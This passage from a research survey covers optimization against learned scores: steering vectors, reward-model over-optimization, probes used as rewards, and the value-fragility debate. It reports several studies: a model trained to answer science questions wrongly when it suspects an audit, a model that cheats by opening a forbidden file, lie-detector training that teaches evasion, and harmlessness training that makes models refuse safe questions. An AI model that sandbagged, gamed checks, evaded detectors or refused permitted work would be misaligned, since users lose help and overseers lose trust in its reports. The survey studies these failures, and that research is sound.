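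A strong push also affects other features, because their directions overlap. Suppose a second feature's direction has a cosine of 0.1 with v, and both features have the same maximum. Pushing the first feature to ten times its maximum then moves the activity along the second direction by that full maximum. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that features with many close neighbours needed a smaller push to make a model refuse requests, because the push also activated neighbours that promote refusal.

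### Concept strength and coherence

More recent studies increase the steering strength step by step and score the outputs. *Steerable by Design* (2026) measured how strongly an output expresses a concept. It also scored fluency and how well the output follows the user's instruction, and combined these two scores into one number that is low if either is low. The table compares two methods, DiffMean and conditioning. DiffMean steers with the difference between average activities, which is how Cho and colleagues built their morality direction. Conditioning requires a model that was given the means of control during its initial training.

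| Method | Strength | Concept score | Fluency and instruction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean, on a version of Pythia-2.8B | 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| DiffMean, on a version of Pythia-2.8B | 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Conditioning, on Mancelle-3B | 3 | 0.37 | 1.30 |
| Conditioning, on Mancelle-3B | 6 | 1.31 | 1.19 |

With DiffMean, the concept score kept rising after the text had become incoherent. At a strength of 4, the fluency and instruction score was 0.04, but the judge model still detected traces of the concept. This is a Goodhart effect, since a higher score no longer indicates a useful answer about the concept. Conditioning produced coherent answers that expressed the concept strongly, so DiffMean's failure does not seem to be an unavoidable result of strong expression. However, the two methods used different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

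Other studies found the same general pattern with different turning points. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), text stayed fluent up to about 40% of the range of steering strengths and then collapsed. The share of outputs showing the concept peaked at the same point. When the same models generated images, coherence declined only gently. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven types of question. All seven target scores rose with steering strength, but strong steering made the output less fluent.

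*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) sorts features into three groups by what happens as steering strength increases. In the first group the effect grows steadily, in the second the text breaks down, and in the third the effect reverses or changes while the text stays coherent. A test at one strength can't distinguish these groups, and a fluency check would miss the third.

### Features for values and emotions

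None of the prompt searches described above was designed to maximize honesty, kindness or harm. Graham and colleagues included refusal among their 205 features, but they compared methods across the whole set. Their most relevant experiment used a different concept, whether a model is being audited. They trained a model to give wrong answers to science questions when its prompt suggested an audit, then used EPO to look for prompts that would trigger this behavior.

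When Graham and colleagues maximized the logits of wrong answers, none of the resulting prompts resembled the real trigger. They then trained a linear classifier on examples of the trigger, a method also commonly used to build value features, and maximized the classifier's direction inside the model. The new prompts were much closer to the real trigger and produced wrong answers almost every time. Maximizing a direction learned from labelled examples can therefore find inputs with the intended effect. But the model's training had tied this concept to one specific behaviour, and they judged success largely by that behaviour, whereas there is no comparably simple test for goodness.

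Steering has come closer to values. For example, Abootorabi and colleagues extracted value directions. *From Stories to Features* (2026), which develops concept directions for use in alignment, found that stronger steering made the target concept more prominent but the answers less fluent and less relevant to the instruction.

The result of steering can depend heavily on the feature, as studies of emotions show. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy produced text with an average coherence of 8.45 out of 10, while steering towards anger produced exceptionally profane text that averaged 2.43. The paper suggests that the anger direction pushed the model's activity into regions the model had never encountered in training. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) asked people to rate how comprehensible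 steered text was. Their ratings varied considerably, especially at high steering strengths, and the study concludes that each emotion needs its own setting.

*Steering at the Source* (2026) tested steering along directions for character traits, including a tendency to make things up. It took a smaller push to destroy coherence when strengthening a trait than when suppressing it, and the loss was more abrupt. Standard tests of knowledge and fluency did not predict this loss. If value features behave the same way, pushing a model towards extreme kindness may be riskier than pushing it away from cruelty by the same amount, even if both look safe on ordinary benchmarks.

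*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises the idea of finding a feature for "aligned with human flourishing" and fixing it at ten times its maximum activation, as Templeton and colleagues did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. It notes that a feature's usefulness depends on whether its top examples really represent it. Another possible problem is that a flourishing feature might only make the model talk about flourishing, just as the bridge feature made Golden Gate Claude talk about the bridge.

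A feature that responds to a concept also does not necessarily control how the model acts on it. A 2026 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's researchers publish interpretability work, describes two features for "green" that look alike. Two such features can both be active on the same prompt while only one affects the output. The article recommends checking which later features each one influences. For a value feature, this would mean checking whether it influences the model's choices or only its recognition of moral language.

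## 2022–2026: reward scores and internal features as training targets

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a popular way to train chat assistants, also optimizes text against a learned scorer. The scorer is a reward model, a network trained to predict human approval. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give each response y a score r(y) for which

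P(people prefer y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y)))

A response that scores 2 points higher than another should be preferred in about 88% of comparisons between them. Developers then train the assistant, called the policy, to write responses that score higher. The reward model's weights stay fixed during this training, so its score is a unit to maximize, like a classifier's logit. But the optimizer changes the policy's distribution over responses instead of a single input.

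### The best policy under a KL penalty

Training usually includes a KL penalty, as it does for image generators. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model writes response y, and π(y) the probability that the trained policy does. The objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The second sum is the KL divergence between the two distributions. It is zero when they are identical and grows as the policy favours responses that the original model would seldom write. The best policy has the same form as the best image distribution did:

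π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = β[log π*(y) − log π₀(y) + log Z]. When we put this into the objective, the terms in π₀ cancel:

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ_y π(y) log[π(y)/π*(y)]

The first term is the same for every policy. The remaining sum is the KL divergence from π*, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

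Its logarithm is log π₀(y) + r(y)/β − log Z, which has the same form as Bayes' rule for images. The term log π₀ corresponds to log p(x), the image prior, but it measures only how likely the original model is to write a text, not whether the text is true or useful.

To see the penalty's effect in the two-feature example, suppose the original model's responses are normally distributed with mean (1, 0.1) and variances 1 and 0.01, and the reward is 2x₁ + 20x₂. With β = 1, the optimal policy's density is proportional to the original density times exp(2x₁ + 20x₂). This is another normal distribution with the same variances, but each feature's mean increases by its variance times its reward weight, which is 1 × 2 = 2 for feature one and 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 for feature two. The new mean is (3, 0.3), the point that the penalized image search reached. The policy's responses vary around this point as much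 as the original model's varied around the old mean, whereas the image search returned only the point itself.

| β | Mean response | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | (1, 0.1) | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 0.2) | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | (3, 0.3) | 12 | 4 |
| 0.5 | (5, 0.5) | 20 | 16 |

Each doubling of the gain in reward costs four times as much KL divergence, so the gain grows with its square root.

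### Over-optimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how much of such a gain is real. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard in place of people. They labeled pairs of responses with this model and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimized responses against one of the smaller models and scored the results with the gold-standard model.

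They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the smaller reward model picks the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold-standard score followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − γd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − γ log d)

where α and γ are constants fitted to the data. The score first rises roughly in proportion to d, then levels off and falls, while the smaller model's own score keeps rising. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2γ), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

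Larger reward models gave higher peaks and gentler declines, and the constants changed smoothly with size. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization but did not over-optimize more. At a given KL divergence, the gold-standard score was about the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty only had the effect of stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

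They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, since optimization moves responses away from those the reward model was trained on. Under their assumptions, independent noise in the reward would make gains smaller than expected but never reverse them.

These experiments used GPT-3 models. A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that over-optimization also occurs in methods that train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, and that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too. Correcting the objective for answer length did not reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse.

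Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given amount of human feedback lets a developer optimize. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold-standard model and trained reward models of up to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For a simplified case in which the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, they proved that

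gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit, σ√(2K), is exactly the gain in the two-feature table. The second doesn't depend on K, so beyond some point more optimization cannot help without more data.

In their experiments, the highest gold-standard score rose in line with √log M, which grows very slowly, by only 40% as M goes from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, √log M fit the data hardly better than log M, but for the two larger ones trained on noiseless labels the difference was statistically significant. The theorem puts an upper limit on the gain but doesn't predict how far quality falls after the peak.

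The true reward also does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Khalaf et al., 2026) finds conditions under which it keeps improving, declines from the start, or declines and then improves. A reward model that scores every response 5 points too high still ranks them perfectly, so selecting on its score does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the responses that an optimizer would pick.

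Over-optimized text can still be readable. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy produced more and more apologies until training collapsed. The optimizer repeated one feature of good answers, much as early activation maximization repeated a fox's ears in its images.

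### Heavy-tailed errors

The KL penalty limits how often the policy can write unlikely responses. It gives little protection if a few responses have enormous scores, because the policy can raise its average score even if it writes them very rarely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out when this happens in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

The answer depends on how quickly very high scores become rare, which is described by the tail of the reward distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the policy writes responses with scores above t a fraction 10/t of the time and otherwise behaves as before, the average reward rises by about 10 or more, whatever the value of t. The table compares this policy's KL divergence when the original model exceeds t with probability 1/t³ (a heavy tail) and with probability e^(−t)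 (a light tail).

| t | How often the policy exceeds t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When reward scores have a heavy tail, a policy can reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence by making its high scores larger and rarer.

Suppose the reward is the true value of a response plus an error, and only the error is heavy-tailed. A policy can then have a huge average reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model. Its average true value is almost the same as the original model's, so the huge reward is nearly all error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. They think training with a simple KL penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and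 the KL divergence.

They also prove that if the true value and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true value without limit. This agrees with El-Mhamdi and Hoang's finding that the tail of the error determines the outcome.

This result relies heavily on the assumption that errors are independent of true value. In one of Kwa and colleagues' counterexamples, the reward is correct for unusually good and unusually bad responses, but has normally distributed errors for responses of middling value. The errors are light-tailed and average zero. Yet selecting for higher and higher rewards eventually brings the expected true value back to that of an unselected response, because the highest scores come from mediocre responses with large errors. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence between error and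 value explains the declines that Gao and colleagues measured.

They examined two open reward models to see which case applies. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normally distributed scores to text written by Llama 7B-chat, which suggests a light tail. They also searched for the highest-scoring input with a faster method related to GCG. The best input they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama would write it with a probability of roughly e^(−1340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in average reward at a KL divergence of about 13. Best-of-n sampling reaches the same divergence when it picks the best of more than a million responses.

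The penalty therefore kept the policy away from strange token sequences, much as an image prior keeps activation maximization from producing static. Such a penalty does less to prevent the policy from exploiting errors in the reward score on text that the original model might plausibly write, such as an unnecessary apology.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence to reduce the heavy-tail problem. Its experiments had to add heavy tails artificially, because common open reward models again looked light-tailed on ordinary prompts. A score with an upper limit, such as a probability, is a simpler protection.

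### A model's own features as the reward

A language model's internal activity contains information about whether its text is accurate or harmful. Instead of using a separate reward model, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity, and use the probe's output as the reward.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes of internal activity as a reward to reduce false claims by the language model Gemma-3-12B-IT. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims in Gemma's answers by searching the web, and trained the probes on the resulting labels. Two probes find claims that are probably false. The model then has to maintain, retract or correct each of these claims, and two more probes estimate whether the retraction or correction is good. Training multiplies that estimate by the original model's ratings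 of whether the response is legible and on topic. The reward probes read the internal activity of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained can't raise the reward by changing the features.

The full system made the model 58% less likely to state something false. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 13 came from its corrections, and 35 came from inserting those corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The same monitoring and inserted corrections produced a reduction of roughly 31% in the untrained model, so much of the 58% does not come from optimizing the feature. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini with web search.

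Prasad and colleagues also looked for Goodhart effects:

- The model could have avoided errors by claiming less, but it made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, against 63.6 before training.
- Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed. The largest fall was two points, on the general-knowledge test MMLU.
- In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.
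- The reward probes selected corrections equally well when they read the trained model's activity instead of the frozen copy's.

These checks are good, but they have an important gap because Gemini both labelled the data for the probes and judged the final answers. A mistake the probes learned from Gemini could therefore raise the reward and still pass the evaluation. Prasad and colleagues audited the labels by hand to reduce this risk. They also say longer training might change the results.

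In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters to combine given numbers into a target number, a task that a program can check exactly. A probe on the model's internal activations ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one about 98% of the time. Using the probe to choose among 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%, but using it as the training reward lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points for one starting model and 22 for another. The model had learned to produce stylistic patterns that were associated with correct answers in the probe's training data.

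Very high accuracy on normal outputs thus did not guarantee accuracy under optimization, as with the image classifiers that gave static a confidence of 99%. Choosing among 16 attempts applies little optimization, and every candidate is something the model would normally write.

When Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe's score by the result of the exact check, wrong answers earned little or nothing however highly the probe scored them, and the collapse did not occur. Other results also favour combining a feature with a second source of reward. The forum post *Mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for RL* (2026) reports adding a reward from sparse-autoencoder features to the usual reward for correct answers. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 64% to 83%, and a test for reward hacking showed no clear increase.

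In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues, also at Goodfire, used a feature as a penalty. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a number puzzle and told it not to open a file that contained the target. When training rewarded only success, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to opening it every time. When they subtracted a score for prohibited actions from the reward, the cheating almost stopped and the model solved at least 96% of the puzzles honestly. Models trained with this penalty also rarely cheated on chess puzzles, which were not part of their training.

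### Maximizing harmlessness

In another experiment, Fel and colleagues came closer to maximizing a value feature. They used Cho and colleagues' method for morality to extract a harmfulness direction from harmful and safe answers. Apart from a KL penalty, the reward depended only on avoiding this direction. They trained two models on harmful requests, Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its tendency to refuse removed. The direction again came from a frozen copy of each model.

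| Measure | Mistral, before | Mistral, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers, on the requests used to choose the saved version | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Harmfulness of answers, on other requests | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Safe questions answered, on the set used to choose the saved version | 98% | 80% | 98% | 86% |
| Safe questions answered, on other questions | 91% | 67% | 89% | 81% |
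| General usefulness, relative to the original | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

Optimizing a single direction nearly eliminated harmful answers, including on requests that were not used to choose the models. However, the models also began to refuse safe questions.

The "after" columns show the versions Fel and colleagues chose from those saved during training: the least harmful ones that still answered at least 80% of one set of safe questions and kept 95% of the original's usefulness. The chosen Mistral version answered exactly 80% of that set, but only 67% of a different set of safe questions. Without such a minimum, the least harmful version would probably have refused even more.

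With much longer training, the answers turned into long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which the feature scored as very harmless. This text is intelligible and recognizably about harmlessness, so it is closer to the caricature in the two-feature example than to static. A repeated refusal really is harmless, so even a perfect measure of harmlessness would have allowed this outcome. Part of the fault therefore lies in making harmlessness the whole objective. The objective had a similar fault when Black and colleagues rewarded an image generator for pictures that were hard to compress, and it drew noise.

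### When training changes the feature

Fel and colleagues also measured what happens to a feature without a frozen copy to protect it. When they let the gradient pass through the probe into the model's own activity, the rate at which the probe ranked harmful answers above safe ones fell from 87% to about 60% within 50 updates. On Mistral, it was 30% after 400 updates. A newly trained probe could still tell the answers apart, so the information had moved to other directions. When they used the same probe only as a reward, with no gradient through its score, the rate was still 84% to 86% after 50 updates.

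Critics of training on interpretability tools expect this kind of damage. The forum post *Goodfire and training on interpretability* repeats the common warning that optimizing against such a tool eventually degrades it, but leaves open whether Goodfire's methods avoid the problem. The frozen copy prevents one form of the damage, but the text can still drift towards whatever scores well on the feature, as the moralizing answers show.

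*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that training with a lie detector can likewise make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector. Honesty was more likely with a more accurate detector, less exploration during training and a stronger KL penalty. A strong penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, so the result depends partly on that model already being honest.

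### Factual features and value features

The work on false claims is the most encouraging of these experiments, but accuracy is easier to optimize than most values because it can be checked. Gemini could look up each claim, and Yeung and Ramaswamy could check each sum, so both teams could tell whether a rising score reflected real improvement. Researchers have no similar reference for checking whether a plan is good. The measures that revealed the excessive refusals worked because people already knew which questions a helpful assistant should answer.

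Accuracy also has an upper limit. Once a date is correct, no change can make it more correct, and a probe that outputs a probability can add little more reward. Harmlessness and kindness, however, come in degrees and compete with other aims, so a policy can keep increasing them at the expense of usefulness or honesty.

Even a factual feature may not represent what its name suggests. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines truth probes trained on examples in which the model is supposed to answer truthfully. In these examples, the true answer is always the answer the task calls for, so a probe that detects either one fits the data perfectly. The difference appears only when a task calls for a lie. This ambiguity is likely to be worse for values. In most texts that researchers would use to train a probe for goodness, the good action is also the one people praise, so the examples would not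 show which of the two the probe had learned.

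## 2009–2026: the dispute over what the images predict for human values

The pessimistic argument about maximizing a learned concept of value is older than almost all the evidence from images. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it reliably preserve the details of human morality. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It would find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might want the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, without caring whether it had done either.

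In both examples, one missing component makes the outcome worthless. Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be this bad, not that every omission would. He is describing expected-utility maximizers, which always choose the option with the best average outcome by their own measure. Most of them would explore only as much as was useful and then spend nearly all their time on the best option they had found.

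### Edge instantiation

Yudkowsky later described a more general problem, edge instantiation, in which the option that scores highest on an objective is a strange and extreme one. The entry *Edge instantiation* in the online reference work Arbital, which he last edited in 2016, includes an example with a learned concept. Bill Hibbard had suggested using pictures of smiling people to teach AI systems the goal of making people smile. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful system would fill all the space it could reach with tiny molecular smiley faces.

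A mass M of material makes M/m smiles of mass m each, so if only the number of smiles counts, the best m is the smallest one that still qualifies as a smile. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued more generally that maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to push the unconstrained aspects to extreme values. For example, a system that maximizes human safety might reduce human freedom to zero.

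Arbital also argues that simple patches will fail. Suppose someone tells a machine to fill a cauldron that holds four buckets of water, and the machine's score rises with the amount of water. It floods the building. If its owner forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other machines to carry the rest. If the score is 1 for at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, the machine may keep pouring to raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. The owner could instead let it accept any plan that is good enough, but flooding the building also qualifies, and some step inside the machine might select that plan for an unrelated reason, such as using less disk space.

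The image experiments support part of this argument. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained their digit network on fooling images, the search kept finding new ones, much as the machine finds a way round each new rule. Image generators and adversarial training worked much better, but neither is a simple patch. Arbital doesn't claim the problem is unsolvable, but warns that a system may behave normally until it can search a larger set of options. Success with a limited search is therefore only weak evidence that a more powerful one would succeed.

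The smiley faces also differ from static that a network labels as a pepper. A molecular smiley face arguably is a smile, so the mistake was to make one value the whole goal, as with the models trained only to be harmless. Only failures like the static show how well networks learn concepts, but a system that maximized its concept of "good" could fail in both ways.

### Faces as an analogy for values

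In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, questioned whether Yudkowsky's examples involve the kind of error that machine learning makes. One example is leaving out boredom, which sets one component of human values to zero. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet image generators almost never leave out the nose. Grace showed eight faces from the website This Person Does Not Exist without picking the best ones, and all of them looked normal, though she admitted she had once seen a face there made of neon green goo. In her view, a child drawing from memory might forget the nose, and a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, but a network that learns from many examples would make smaller errors.

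Grace adds that some error must be tolerable, because people's values differ too. If every small difference led to disaster, a future shaped by one person's values would be a disaster by another's. She asks for a concrete description of a goal close enough to human values that a well-trained system might learn it, but catastrophic if pursued.

Whether such a goal exists depends on what "close" means. Let U(s) be the true value of an outcome s, and let V(s) be the learned score. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If s* is the truly best outcome and s′ is the one with the highest learned score, then

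U(s′) ≥ V(s′) − ε ≥ V(s*) − ε ≥ U(s*) − 2ε

If the learned score is within ε of the true value for every outcome, then the outcome with the highest score has a true value at most 2ε below the best available. But training mainly reduces the average error on typical examples, which doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a million outcomes have true values between 0 and 10, and the learned score is right for all of them except one, which is worth 0 but scored at 100. The average error is only 0.0001, but maximizing the score selects the worthless outcome.

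A possible answer to Grace's request is a system that learned from human judgements of camera footage. It could give its highest score to a world where someone has tampered with the cameras so that everything looks fine. Its scores would still be right in nearly every ordinary case, because the cameras usually show what is there.

### The most facelike image

Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to Grace on Twitter, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He accepted that networks can learn what a face is, but said that using them to generate the most facelike thing possible produces something that doesn't look much like a human face. He was appealing to the results of activation maximization.

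Some people objected that his request was ambiguous. A face generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Setting all of the numbers to zero, their most probable value, gives an ordinary face, though not necessarily the most probable picture. If "most facelike" means the face produced by the most probable numbers, the most facelike image looks human.

Defenders of Soares answered that a planner wants the best outcome, not the likeliest one. Someone who wants an excellent essay has little use for the essay that a language model considers most probable, which might be a single word or, if the comparison corrects for length, the same word repeated many times. To find an excellent essay, the system needs a measure of quality that still works on the essay that scores highest. Generating faces doesn't test this, because a generator only has to produce typical examples.

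This reply identifies a gap in Grace's analogy, but it assumes that a system would use its measure of quality alone. Diffusion models with classifier guidance combine a classifier's score with a model of likely pictures, and in Dhariwal and Nichol's experiments, a tenfold increase in the weight of the score did not produce alien images. Earlier work had also partly answered Soares's challenge by 2022. Le and colleagues' face unit yielded a blurred but recognizable face in 2011, and plain gradient ascent on Santurkar and colleagues' robust classifier produced recognizable objects in 2019. Those searches were limited, though, so they may not have found the highest-scoring images.

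Another objection is that the image that would most excite the face-detecting parts of a human brain might look very strange, though nobody knows what it is. People clearly know what faces are, so if that image is strange, a strange maximum doesn't show that a system lacks the concept. Building a system that searches for the maximum would still be dangerous.

People also find plans harder to judge than faces. A network that learned perfectly from people's judgements would learn which plans look good to them, including some that are terrible.

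The harm from mistakes differs as well. If a face generator fails once in a million pictures, someone sees a strange face and the developers can correct the fault. The same failure rate could be unacceptable for a system whose decisions are irreversible. Grace's evidence is about how often a generator fails, which is little help in estimating how much harm a single failure could do.

### Natural concepts and proxies for them

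In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a reason to expect neural networks to learn human values at all, starting with the example of trees. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about its trees, but no single part of the simulation corresponds to "tree". Many neural networks do have a neuron or direction that responds to trees, although nobody designed them to represent trees that way.

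Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of whatever information about an object is relevant far away from it. A tree's height and location have predictable effects at a distance, but the exact positions of its molecules have almost none, because random influences in between obscure them. A network with limited capacity predicts better if it keeps the summary and drops the rest, so different networks should arrive at similar concepts. He thinks "human" is also a natural abstraction, and that it includes information about human values just as "tree" includes information about branching patterns. In 2020 he gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would contain a simple representation of human values.

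A system can represent human values without acting on them. In Wentworth's hopeful scenario, a predictive model that already represents human values is trained further on human feedback. Feedback is only a proxy for what people value, because people make mistakes and can be misled. The system could score well by using its concept of human values, but it could score even better by modelling exactly how people produce the feedback, mistakes included. It will use its concept of human values only if the feedback is accurate enough to point to those values but too noisy for the system to work out how people produce it. Wentworth says such feedback may not exist.

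Wentworth put the chance of success at this stage at 10% to 20%, and at about 10% for the whole path in the short term. He most expects the approach to fail by producing a system that learns to look as if it is doing what people want. Trying several training methods and keeping the systems that seem to behave well would make this worse, because that also selects for appearances. But if the approach did work, he thinks the result would be unusually good, since the system would pursue an essentially correct model of human values and could help design its successors. He has since narrowed his claim, and is now more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions but doesn't assume that human values themselves are.

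Static can excite an image network's units for peppers, even though peppers are presumably as natural a concept as trees, so a concept's being natural doesn't guarantee that the unit for it is accurate. Wentworth's account explains why networks should agree about trees in an ordinary forest, but it doesn't imply that a unit will be accurate on inputs that no forest produces.

Some evidence from images also supports his view. Feather and colleagues found that people usually recognized a network's metamers when other networks did. This would make sense if networks share a concept with people and each adds its own errors. If so, a search could avoid many errors by requiring several networks to agree. Agreement between a few similar networks gives limited protection, though, since Nguyen and colleagues also found fooling images for an average of three networks.

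### Whether better models have more robust concepts

In *Dialogue* (2026), a written conversation, the AI researcher known as davidad says he thinks that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the leading language models learned a natural abstraction of what it means to be good, whereas earlier models had only mirrored human values. He had previously taken AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games far better than people, as strong evidence that strategic ability can develop without moral ability. He still thinks this is possible, but he now believes that the most efficient way to acquire strategic ability involves learning nearly all human concepts and finding more coherent versions of them, which would make alignment much easier.

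The other participant denies that anyone, human or machine, has discovered such an abstraction. He argues that people's moral intuitions and moral theories both fail badly outside familiar situations, and that language models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt. The first point is a serious problem for any test of robustness, because people may not know the right answer for a society unlike any that has existed.

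The evidence for davidad's claim is weak. He says that existing benchmarks capture this understanding poorly, that question-and-answer tests don't capture it at all, and that his own confidence returned through talking to the models. He also accepts that models still often try to deceive their users and don't robustly act on the concept, comparing them to a student who understands calculus but makes mistakes in an exam. Even a very good conversation only shows how a model behaves on the kind of text people write, not which text or plan would most strongly activate its concept of goodness.

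Researchers have found mixed results when testing systems under optimization. Larger reward models withstood optimization better in the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, but Gupta and colleagues could still fool a modern vision transformer, and the most robust image classifiers needed special training. Greater capability can therefore make a concept more robust, but training a better predictor doesn't reliably do so.

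### Acting on values without searching for the maximum

The argument so far assumes that a system searches for whatever its concept of value scores highest. *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (Turner, 2022) argues against building agents this way. Suppose developers want an AI that makes diamonds, so they train one part to propose plans and another, the grader, to predict how many diamonds each plan will produce. If the first part becomes fully devoted to getting high grades, it will search for the plan with the highest grade, which may be one that fools the grader. A better grader makes such a plan harder to find, but the first part still has a motive to look for it. Turner argues that this agent's goal is high grades and that its developers have given it no reason to pursue diamonds.

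The alternative is an agent whose values influence how it thinks and acts. An agent that values diamonds would look for diamonds, and it would avoid fooling its own grader because that doesn't produce any. Turner gives himself as an example. He doesn't search for the romantic relationship that would most strongly activate his concept of an awesome relationship, and he doesn't want to, though he might well be drawn to such an option if he were already considering it. On this view, activation maximization shows what happens when an optimizer searches for whatever most strongly activates a concept, and an agent can act on the concept without doing that search.

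Grace reaches a similar conclusion from economics. True utility maximization is computationally intractable, so every real agent falls short of it, and she sees no strong reason for companies to get as close to it as they can. If maximizers tend to cause harm whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers will prefer systems that predictably carry out a role, just as employers often prefer predictable people. She imagines a household robot that keeps the house tidy entirely through learned reflexes and never looks for a strange new way to do it.

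This is plausible for tidying a house, but less so for problems that nobody has solved. A system that can reliably solve those must find methods that people haven't found, so it has to search among unfamiliar plans even if it never represents its goal as a number to maximize.

Turner's agent faces the same difficulty when it compares many plans. Suppose it thinks of plans one at a time and chooses the one it values most, and one plan in a million has a flaw that makes it look better than any sound plan. If the agent compares ten plans, it has a 0.001% chance of meeting a flawed one. If it compares ten million, it will meet about ten and choose one of them, even though it never tried to fool itself. People typically compare only a few options, so Turner's example doesn't show what would happen to an agent that can compare millions.

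One commenter on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* offers the defence that a sufficiently thoughtful agent would also ask whether its planning method was good. It would predict that choosing the highest-scoring of all possible plans would give it one that only looks good, and would reject this method as harmful to its own interests. People do something similar when they distrust an investment because the promised returns are too high.

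The defence works if the agent can tell which plans are deceptive, but it has to judge them with its own knowledge and values, which may contain the same errors. A plan that its designers would see as exploiting a flaw might seem to the agent like a clever idea they hadn't thought of. The defence is strongest when the agent's values are right and its predictions are uncertain, because it then has good reason to be careful. If its values are slightly wrong, reflection may only help it pursue them more effectively.

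Turner's argument also concerns how an agent plans, not how developers train it. Training against a flawed score can teach a system to exploit the score's flaws without any intent to deceive, as in Black and colleagues' turtle example. An agent that avoids searching for adversarial inputs could therefore still get its values from a training process that has already found some.

### Quantilizers

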